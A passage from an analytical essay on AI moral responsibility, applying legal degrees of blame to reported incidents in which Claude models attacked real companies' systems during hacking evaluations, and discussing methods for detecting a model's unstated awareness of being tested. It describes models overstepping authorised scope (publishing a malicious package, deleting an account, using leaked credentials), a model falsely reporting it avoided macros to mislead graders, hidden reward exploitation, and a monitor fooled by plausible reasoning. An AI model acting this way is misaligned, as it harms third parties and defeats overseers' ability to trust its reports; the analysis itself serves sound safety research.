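The argument depends most on moral understanding. For Semler, this includes being able to explain why an act is wrong, follow someone else's explanation and apply it to a new case. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that we need some sense of what pain and pleasure are to understand other people's pain, even if we needn't have felt every kind ourselves. Semler replies that our own experience helps less than we think. Having been sad doesn't teach someone what depression is like. None of us can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we still understand why it's wrong to make one suffer.

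These examples show that we can understand experiences we haven't had, but everyone in them has felt something. A critic can accept that we understand octopuses without sharing their pain and still think that a being that had never felt anything would have no basis for such understanding. Semler admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that this part of her argument is somewhat speculative. She claims that she has at least shifted the burden of proof to her opponents, who must explain what feeling adds to moral understanding.

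It isn't obvious that the burden of proof has shifted, since the only uncontroversial moral agents we know of are conscious people. But Semler asks a good question about a being with no inner experience that hurts someone, can explain exactly why this was wrong, and offers to pay for the injuries. Her opponents have to say what else it would need to understand. If they answer that it would need to feel sorry, they are relying on a theory that makes emotion central to responsibility, and Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who hold such a theory.

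A critic could also require something other than feeling. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, argues that people can answer for what they do because they can make up their own minds. They commit to a claim, stand by it over time, withdraw it if it is mistaken, and defend it when asked. A cat that has learned what the sound of a tin opener means has experiences, but it can't do this. Language models often change their answers during a conversation, but Rousse asks whether they are correcting an earlier commitment or just reacting to new text. Semler's robot could perhaps do most of what Rousse lists. But Rousse treats these as the abilities of a subject that has experiences, so he and Semler might still disagree about a robot that had the abilities but felt nothing.

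The bomber could fail Semler's test for a simpler reason. It knew that the soldiers had surrendered and that its bombs would kill them, but nothing in the story shows that it understood why killing prisoners is wrong. Sparrow excuses child soldiers, who can certainly suffer, because they can't fully grasp the moral side of what they do and so can't connect a punishment with their crime. This suggests that moral understanding may matter more than the ability to suffer. If lacking it excuses a child, it could also excuse the bomber, whether or not the bomber feels anything.

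### What blaming a machine would achieve

In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to blame an AI system, separately from whether the system deserves it. They list the useful things that blame does among people and check which of these it would still do when directed at an AI system. They consider systems that are agents in the minimal sense that they represent how things are, have goals, and act on both.

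They give up on retribution, partly because blame probably can't harm current systems and partly because they see nothing good in harming the guilty. Blame could change the behaviour of a system built to learn from it. It might even work better on such a system than on people, who tend to get defensive or blame someone else.

But most of their argument doesn't depend on the machine responding. They imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. When pedestrians blame the car, they are protesting against the danger, showing other people what they care about, and starting a conversation about how cars should behave. Pedestrians can do this even if the car registers nothing, just as people condemn slaveholders who died long ago. Blame also helps people manage relationships. An employer who finds that his butler has been careless with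 the staff plan may give the job to someone else, and he could respond to careless software in much the same way.

Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They add that the main moral objection to blaming the innocent, that it harms them unfairly, doesn't apply if the machine can't be harmed.

Blaming the machine might still harm the victims by distracting attention from the people who built it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr criticises the habit of describing software in human terms, such as "learning" and "hallucinating". According to the magazine's introduction to his essay, the more we humanise these systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility.

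Altehenger and Menges accept that this is a real worry, and that it will sometimes be a good enough reason to blame only the company. But they reply that in other cases no human will be at fault, or a victim will need support immediately when the real culprit isn't there. They give the example of a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who tells it off shows the other customers that she sides with the people it made wait.

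She could do that just as well by complaining to the manager, who can do something about it. The argument has this weakness in general, because people can usually protest and show solidarity by blaming a company, which can answer them. The comparison with slaveholders doesn't help much either. We condemn slaveholders because we think they were responsible for what they did, and whether a machine can be responsible is what is in dispute.

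The reply most relevant to the bomber is that sometimes no human is at fault. The dead soldiers' relatives might find some relief in condemning the aircraft, and this could help remind everyone that killing prisoners is wrong. But Sparrow thinks the relatives are owed someone who can accept responsibility for the deaths, and an aircraft that isn't responsible can't do that. Blaming it might therefore help them and still leave no one responsible.

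### The officer who didn't know

Sparrow excuses the commander because he couldn't control the aircraft's decision. Under the knowledge standard, the commander might also be excused because he didn't know what the aircraft would do. He can easily say this about an unpredictable weapon, and it may still be true even after something has gone wrong.

Suppose an officer is using an autonomous aircraft for the first time, and the manual says only that it may occasionally behave unexpectedly. That warning may be too vague to make him aware of any particular risk, in which case he isn't reckless if the aircraft kills a civilian. If a gun with a bent sight killed a civilian, its crew would find out what was wrong, and they would be reckless to fire it near a village again before fixing it. But the officer may learn very little from one death caused by a learning system. It might have been a fluke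 or due to the light that day, and the system may have changed since then. If the aircraft kills someone else in quite different circumstances, he can say, perhaps honestly, that he had no idea this would happen.

The doctrine of wilful blindness might apply to an officer who cancelled the investigation into the first death, but not to an officer who asked the engineers for an explanation and found that they had none.

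Still, after the first death, the officer knows that the aircraft can kill the wrong people and that nobody can tell him when it will. A man who fires a rifle through a closed door doesn't know whether anyone is behind it, and that is why he shouldn't fire. Whether the officer is reckless depends on how large the risk seemed to him, what he hoped to gain, and whether he could have avoided the risk, perhaps by keeping the aircraft away from places where soldiers were likely to surrender.

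This traces the blame back to his decision to launch the aircraft. Unlike taking a dog on errands, launching a weapon when nobody can predict whom it will attack is a serious fault in itself. It isn't as bad as ordering the death of prisoners, though, because an officer who gave that order would be killing them on purpose, while this one is at worst reckless about deaths he would have forbidden. So someone is to blame for taking the risk, but perhaps nobody is to blame for a deliberate massacre. That still leaves a gap, though a smaller one than Sparrow suggests.

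Armed forces could close the rest of the gap by holding the officer responsible for whatever the aircraft does. Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the officer. The history of strict liability supports him, because judges accepted it mostly where the accused had little to lose, which is not true of an officer accused of a war crime.

It would be fairer to make it harder for anyone to claim ignorance. Commanders could require tests in realistic conditions and a record of why the system chose each target, and ground the aircraft after any wrongful death until someone had explained it. An officer who launched the aircraft before then would be knowingly breaking a rule, even if he did not know whom it would kill next.

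## Three Claude models that broke into real companies during tests

Sparrow could stipulate what his bomber knew, but in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to work out what three of its Claude models had known when they broke into the computer systems of three real organisations. The models were taking security tests. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access.

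A soldier who fires live shells while believing he is in a drill has made a mistake about the facts, and we use the ordinary degrees of blame to judge how far that mistake excuses him. We can try applying them to the models by asking how we would judge a person who had believed and done the same things. This doesn't settle whether a model can deserve blame.

### Two accounts of the same runs

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked another company, so Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. The two victims it had been able to contact had not noticed anything.

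Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that a misconfiguration had left them open to the internet. The prompt didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models had been through their usual safety training, but they ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

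In July Anthropic said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated, and that the affair was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On 9 September it withdrew much of this. It now thought that the models had been biased towards seeing a simulation, and it regretted making strong claims about their beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

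For the second account, Anthropic used two methods that no court can use on a defendant. It returned each model to a chosen point in the run and asked the model what it thought was happening. It also changed the evidence at that point and ran the model forward many times to see whether it would act differently.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target, without success. Then it found a real company with almost the same name. It noted with some excitement that this was a real website, counted 433 users, downloaded their email addresses and deleted an account. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but never stopped because of this. In two of them,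 it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Even if Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, it may not have known that it had no permission to attack it. Companies often pay security testers to break into their real systems. American hacking law makes the same distinction, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns access "without authorization". A tester who went to the wrong building because it had the right name on the door would know that the building was real, but not that they had no permission to break in.

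When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was dealing with a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. The re-runs suggest that these answers were sincere. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the real site (67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A model that was only pretending to have permission would be less likely to stop when it saw such a banner.

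Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission. Its mistake resembles that of Morissette, who knew the bomb casings were real but thought nobody wanted them. Under the Code, a mistake like that defeats a charge that requires knowledge.

His belief was easier to defend, though, because rusting metal on a bombing range looks abandoned, whereas a working website with hundreds of users looks like somebody's business. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. Without being asked, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

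That sounds like negligence, though there is also a case for recklessness. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to an unrelated real company. That is a substantial risk of attacking strangers, and winning an exercise doesn't justify it. But Opus 4.7 may not have considered the possibility until it was asked, and its written reasoning gives little sign that it had. Similarly, if you ask a man who is about to kick in a door whether a child could be behind it, he may say "yes, of course" even though the thought hadn't crossed his mind before. He was negligent until you asked, and he becomes reckless if he then kicks the door. A 25% chance is also too low for wilful blindness, which requires a high probability.

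Anthropic calls the attack reckless, but it defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. That definition doesn't require awareness of the risk, so it covers much of what a lawyer would call negligence. Under the Code's definitions, Opus 4.7 was probably seriously negligent.

### Mythos 5 argues itself back into the simulation

Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a different fictional company. It found a document saying that the company's staff would install a certain software package, and it noticed that the package did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python software. If it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

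Early on, Mythos 5 remarked that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". But it then decided that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic, one reason was that it didn't recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine. Another was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

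Mythos 5 never seriously reopened the question. It spent more than a thousand further actions trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When 15 outside systems later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's database.

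Suppose the props department tells an actor that a gun holds blanks. He notices that it feels too heavy and says aloud that it would be unforgivable to fire a live round at a colleague. Then he reasons that good props are supposed to feel real, and he pulls the trigger. He didn't know that the gun held a live round, but most of us would still call him reckless, because he had thought of the danger and could have checked the gun.

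Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test either, and it seems to have kept some doubt. When Anthropic took it back to a point shortly after it had committed to the plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Even 5% is a lot to accept when the harm is malware on strangers' computers and the benefit is a test score. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, the same challenge led it to retreat to complete certainty 56% of the time and to stop or cut back its plans 7% of the time.

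A defence lawyer would point out that Mythos 5 published the package at around action 1,400, by which time it almost never acknowledged any danger when asked. A court that looked only at that moment might find that it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and so did not consciously disregard any danger. The player who forgot about the loophole raises the same problem, but blame is much easier to trace back here. The player's earlier choice was only a bit underhand, whereas Mythos 5 chose to go ahead with publishing malware just after writing down why this might be terrible. That earlier recklessness seems serious enough to extend the blame to what came later.

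Wilful blindness is a worse fit. The Supreme Court's test requires a deliberate step to avoid the truth, such as Pentalpha withholding information from its own lawyer. Mythos 5 took no such step. It read whatever came back from the network and explained it away, and reasoning badly isn't obviously a way of avoiding the truth on purpose. The Code doesn't require a deliberate step, but it exempts anyone who actually believes that the fact does not exist, as Mythos 5 claimed to. So neither version covers Mythos 5 unless it didn't really believe this.

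Anthropic has some reason to doubt the claim. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier context, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said that it was seeing such signs at about 1% of its actions. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, against 13%). But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and only weak hints of hidden doubt in its internal activity.

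The 79% figure is useful for a charge of negligence in any case. Philosophers who blame people for missing what they should have noticed usually require that those people were able to notice it. A court has to guess at that ability, but Anthropic could come close to measuring it, because the copies had the same abilities as the model in the incident and could usually tell.

Mythos 5's beliefs may not have made much difference to what it did. In re-runs, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model settled on its plan. The share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of re-runs, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and that worked every time. An honest mistake excuses people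 largely because they would have behaved differently if they had known better. Mythos 5 would have behaved differently if it had been certain, but strong evidence wasn't enough. A person who holds back only when harm is certain fits the legal meaning of reckless.

Even the word "know" is hard to apply here. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. We would say that a person who had read such a reminder a few minutes ago knew what it said. The reminder was still in the text Mythos 5 was working from, so the information was available, but the model's own recent activity had largely outweighed it.

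The models had some excuse, because the prompt was false and designers of these exercises add realistic details on purpose. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulations or have no contact with the real world, and Anthropic thinks this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A man who had spent much of his life on film sets would likewise be slow to believe that a gun was real. This makes the first wrong guess easier to forgive, but it hardly excuses the next thousand actions.

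### The research model that stopped

The third model was unreleased and about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. Unlike the other two, it investigated by running a long series of tests, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It thought the machines near its old target were other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

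The model worked hard to find out whether it was on the real internet, so it is hard to accuse it of wilful blindness. For most of the run it seems to have made an honest but not very reasonable mistake. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from its investigation pointed to the real internet, while the model itself read only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the same wrong answer 75% of the time. When questioned, it always conceded at least some bias.

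Even if it had been right about being in a simulation, it might also have been trespassing, because it isn't obvious that it was allowed to attack other contestants' machines. Like Opus 4.7, it seems to have assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach.

In July, Anthropic pointed out that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, and said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The re-runs made this look much less reassuring. They started from the moment the model recognised the real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. Anthropic doesn't know what would have happened after those ten actions. The model would probably have stopped eventually if each decision was fairly independent of the last, but otherwise it might have carried on indefinitely.

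It isn't clear that the re-runs should count against the research model. A burglar who turns back at the door of a child's bedroom gets some credit, and we don't ask how often he would have gone in if the same night were repeated. Whether the re-runs matter depends on whether we blame agents for what they do or for how little they care about other people. The research model did stop, so the re-runs are irrelevant on the first view. They matter a good deal on the second, because they suggest that whatever made it stop was usually too weak to do so. People must often get credit for this kind of luck too, but we can't re-run their choices to find out when.

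Two other results count in its favour. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off, so it was responding to the victim being real. When Anthropic offered it a way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task in every re-run within four turns of finding its target gone.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit its test but couldn't. The case dates from January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. The model had accidentally knocked its target offline. It realised the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it got into a third party's machine, which it took for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. It never asked whether it had permission.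 A person who did this would have been careless with strangers, but would also have a serious complaint against whoever had kept them from quitting.

### Grading Anthropic and Irregular

Neither company meant to attack anyone or knew that the environments were open. Anthropic certainly knew that it was running models skilled at hacking without their usual filters, and that this was safe only in a sealed environment, but it seems to have assumed that the environments were sealed. The remaining kind of fault to consider is negligence.

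Anthropic itself says the two companies could have checked every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs as the tests ran, and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Irregular could have found out that its fictional company shared a name with a real website. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity, so there was time to notice. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), found it concerning that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests in real time.

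These were fairly ordinary precautions, like checking what is behind the targets at a shooting range. Whether skipping them was the "gross deviation" that the Code requires depends partly on what other careful companies were doing. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue. Because the four companies relied on the same supplier, this is closer to one lapse repeated than to four separate ones, which makes it weaker evidence that the flaw was easy to miss.

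Dividing the blame between Anthropic and Irregular is harder. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between them, without saying who had misunderstood what. Meta was more direct about its own case, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Irregular has not helped outsiders decide. A spokesperson declined to go into details when Martin asked whether any other clients had been affected, for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Irregular published a post-mortem a week later, which the computer scientist Alan Woodward called heavy on "marketing spin", as quoted in The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

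Irregular says it told the four companies about the flaw in late July. After that, none of them could claim ignorance of it, and another break-in by the same route would look reckless.

AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports that the publication Effort put all the blame on the humans, partly because the hacking stopped once engineers told the models not to attack real systems. The re-runs give this some support, since a clear enough instruction usually worked, but Mythos 5 kept going despite almost anything short of that. Blaming the companies also doesn't leave less blame for the models. If a props master hands over a loaded gun by mistake, an actor who noticed its weight and fired it anyway is still at fault.

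Anthropic knew more about the risks when it made another decision about Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, and only one had practised early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. The other version hadn't, and had learned through penalties not to ask unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably made Mythos 5 worse. The decision wasn't reckless, because the drop in scores was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, but somebody at Anthropic did see a small warning and chose convenience.

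Judging companies by what they knew also gives them a reason not to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a duty to report incidents begins only when a company knows about them. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to be reasonably sure that there were no other incidents. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and its victims might never have found out. It would be fairer to require companies to monitor their tests, and to blame them for not doing so whether or not any incidents are found.

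### How much weight the grades can bear

All these verdicts depend on what the models believed, and most of the evidence for that is what they wrote. Written reasoning can leave things out, and the models' answers to Anthropic's questions changed with the wording. A plausible excuse can also mislead a reader. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, also a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, because it accepted that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

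Anthropic also ran the whole investigation itself. Claude models did much of the grading, and staff could not check all of it by hand. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to prefer the operational explanation. To its credit, it then published a harsher one. It has also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the most serious case.

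METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, should provide an independent check. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks. METR has since published other work on Anthropic, but not this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's report of 5 November as separate from its inquiry into the hacking.

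Comparing the three models is also risky, because they had different tasks and saw different evidence. Anthropic later tested several models on the same artificial exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. So Mythos 5's conduct in the real incident probably wasn't due to chance.

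In all of those harmful runs, the model had said that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. If we grade only by belief, a model that correctly guesses that a fake PyPI is fake is no better than one that makes the same guess, on equally poor grounds, about the real PyPI. The difference is whether someone remembered to disconnect the internet. An agent that often can't tell the two apart takes a risk each time it relies on that guess, even when nobody gets hurt.

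## Unstated awareness of being tested: how researchers find out what a model knows

The Claude models that broke into real companies wrote at length that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic later regretted believing them. A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for detecting this by translating the numbers inside a model into English. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method found signs that Claude took its task for a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular measure of models' programming ability.

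Claude rarely said that it suspected it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) covers sixteen tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of runs on only one of them, in which it had a chance to blackmail an engineer. It therefore mentioned a test on at most 5% of the SWE-bench problems, and perhaps on none. In another test, of whether Claude would take destructive actions such as deleting important files, the method found signs of suspicion in 16% of runs, but Claude never mentioned any. The method found such signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

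A model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is watching deserves less credit, and a model that does damage because it thinks the situation isn't real may deserve less blame. Before making either judgment about Claude, we need to know whether the figures show that it knew, or even believed, it was being tested.

### From numbers to English

As a model processes each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A pattern in these numbers that carries information, such as which language the text is in, is called an internal representation. Nobody can tell what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

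The researchers start with three copies of the model. The first reads text as usual, and the researchers record an activation, a set of numbers from about two-thirds of the way through its calculations. They feed this to the second copy, the verbaliser, which writes a short description of it. The third copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original numbers from the description alone. If the description captured what was in the activation, the prediction should be close.

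Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, and it adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them. To score the pair, the researchers divide the average squared error of the reconstructions by the error from always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from one. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

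An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it on summaries by another Claude model, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They admit that this "deliberately leads the witness". These examples alone bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, so the later training adds information. But the verbaliser learned to write as if it were reporting thoughts by training on examples that another model had made up.

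The score doesn't directly reward truth, so the verbaliser could have invented a private code that only the reconstructor understood. The researchers found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But they did find many false details, such as a statement that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring words, so Anthropic recommends trusting repeated themes rather than single statements.

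Its measure of suspicion doesn't follow this advice. The researchers picked 50 random points in each of Claude's responses, and a grading model checked the description of each point for a reference to being tested. A single such reference was enough to count the whole run as suspicious. If each description had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, and the false alarms were independent, about 5% of runs would be wrongly counted. In practice, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The 26% is well above that, although with only 50 sessions the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be 1% or 10%.

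The researchers say that the measure can show whether Claude was more suspicious in one test than in another, but not how confident it was in either, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Claude was 26% sure.

### Whose suspicion is it?

The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, which is good at recognising tests. Suppose an activation records only that the text is a bug report in a certain format. The verbaliser might recognise the format and add that this is a test, even if the model reading the bug report had not concluded this. A court would have the same worry about an interpreter who improves a witness's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think it is less likely because the verbaliser sees a single activation and not the whole text.

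They tried to check this by changing how likely Claude was to suspect a test. For example, they had Claude turn a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment in a lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests they rewrote this way, though several of the differences were too small to mean much. They also added a pattern of activity associated with being told about a test to Claude's activations. This raised measured suspicion on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it.

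A critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), accepts these experiments but concludes only that some internal state tracks the difference between a test and real use. That seems right. The state might be a belief that someone is testing Claude, or it might just record that the text sounds like an exam question. A more realistic prompt would weaken the state in either case.

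*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which a verbaliser's explanations drew on its own processing rather than that of the model it was describing. By the paper's definitions, reading activations can beat reading the transcript only if the activations contain something that isn't in the model's input. SWE-bench is therefore a poor test of the method, because a well-informed reader could recognise the problems by reading them.

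Researchers can test the method more fairly on secrets they have planted themselves. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried it on models trained to conceal a particular word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by describing how the trained models' activations differed from those of the original models. The method was worse than the best alternatives at spotting models in which narrow training had caused much wider misbehaviour.

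Anthropic ran a harder test with a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. Automated investigators with the new method discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. Since even the new method failed at least 85% of the time, an investigation like this that finds no guilty knowledge is only weak evidence that there was none.

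### What would count as a belief

A language model might predict text better if it keeps track of what is true, just as keeping track of predators helped our ancestors leave descendants, which is what evolution rewarded. Some sceptics say that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model gets the reward.

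Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which is a matter of degree. The first is accuracy. If a model has beliefs, most of them should be true on simple subjects where it ought to know the answer. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the model takes a sentence to be true. One type of probe was right more than 80% of the time on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

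The second criterion is coherence. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. But many things besides the model's own beliefs are coherent. For example, a pattern that represented what most Westerners believe might pass the same checks.

Uniformity requires the same representation to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience, because we could hardly find beliefs that a model stored differently for every topic. Some evidence counts against uniformity. In one study, the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

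Finally, the model must use the representation when it writes its answer. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers reverse its representation of whether umbrellas keep people dry, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it probably relied on that representation.

Claude's suspicion is fairly accurate, since signs of it are much more common in tests than in real use. There is also some evidence that it is uniform, because the same intervention raised it on six different tests. Coherence is harder to judge, because if Claude believed it was being tested, it should also have expected that nobody would run its code, and Anthropic's measure doesn't cover that expectation.

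In a related experiment, researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The description therefore seems to have picked out something that Claude was acting on, though the effect was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

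Even if Claude had some kind of belief about being tested, "knew" is probably too strong a word for it. The *Model Penal Code*'s looser standard, the one for knowing a fact, still requires awareness of a high probability, and researchers can't show that with a method that can't measure how confident a model was. On this evidence, it is safer to say that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested.

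### Facts learned and facts noticed

A doctor learns at medical school that penicillin can kill people who are allergic to it, and she learns from a chart that her patient is allergic. She can't knowingly endanger him by prescribing it unless she knows both facts.

A model also gets its facts in two ways. Training stores some in its internal settings, which every copy of the model shares. The model picks up others from the text of its current task and normally loses them when the task ends, because a standard model keeps no memories between runs. When we ask whether a model deserves blame, we are usually asking whether it knew a fact of the second kind, such as that a website belonged to a real company.

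It can be hard to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested or only recognises a type of problem. For example, Anthropic counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of suspicion. But if Claude learned during training what these problems look like, it could recognise one without concluding that anyone was testing it now. Similarly, a pianist playing at a wedding may recognise a piece from an exam syllabus without thinking she is being examined.

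"Claude" can also mean either the model or a single running copy of it. Many copies run at once, and if one notices that it is in a test, the others don't find out. When separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real, this showed what the model could notice but not what the copy in the break-in knew. The law often treats an employee's knowledge as the company's, partly because employees are supposed to pass on what they learn. That reasoning doesn't apply to copies that can't communicate with each other.

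### Four kinds of evidence

Asking a model is the easiest way to find out what it knows, but a question such as "Is this a test?" gives the model a reason to look back over the whole text and connect clues it hadn't connected before. The model may also lie or be wrong about itself. Earlier research at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer.

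A model may also fail to state something that its activations contain. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small, publicly available model. The researchers asked it to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They tried 32 wordings of the question, and with almost all of them the model answered more accurately from a verbaliser's descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself.

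The verbaliser may have added something of its own, but the model probably had information that it failed to use when asked directly. The babysitter who isn't thinking about the child's allergy can still tell you about it at once if you ask. This model is more like the woman who picked out her anniversary necklace but couldn't say what day it was.

Reading the chain of thought is more like overhearing someone than interviewing them, so it avoids leading questions. It still misses whatever the model doesn't write down, as with the reward for even numbers. In another case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to write a program without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it meant to mislead whoever graded the work, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning. A juror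 could have inferred that intent from the false statement alone, because people rarely deny by accident something they have just done.

Written reasoning can also reveal suspicions that the new method misses. In the blackmail test, Claude stated in writing that it suspected a test more often than the method detected suspicion. The researchers had looked at only fifty points in responses several thousand words long, so they could easily have missed a brief remark. But even the descriptions of activations at words right next to Claude's written suspicions didn't mention them. The researchers don't yet know whether the activations at those points lacked the thought or the verbaliser left it out.

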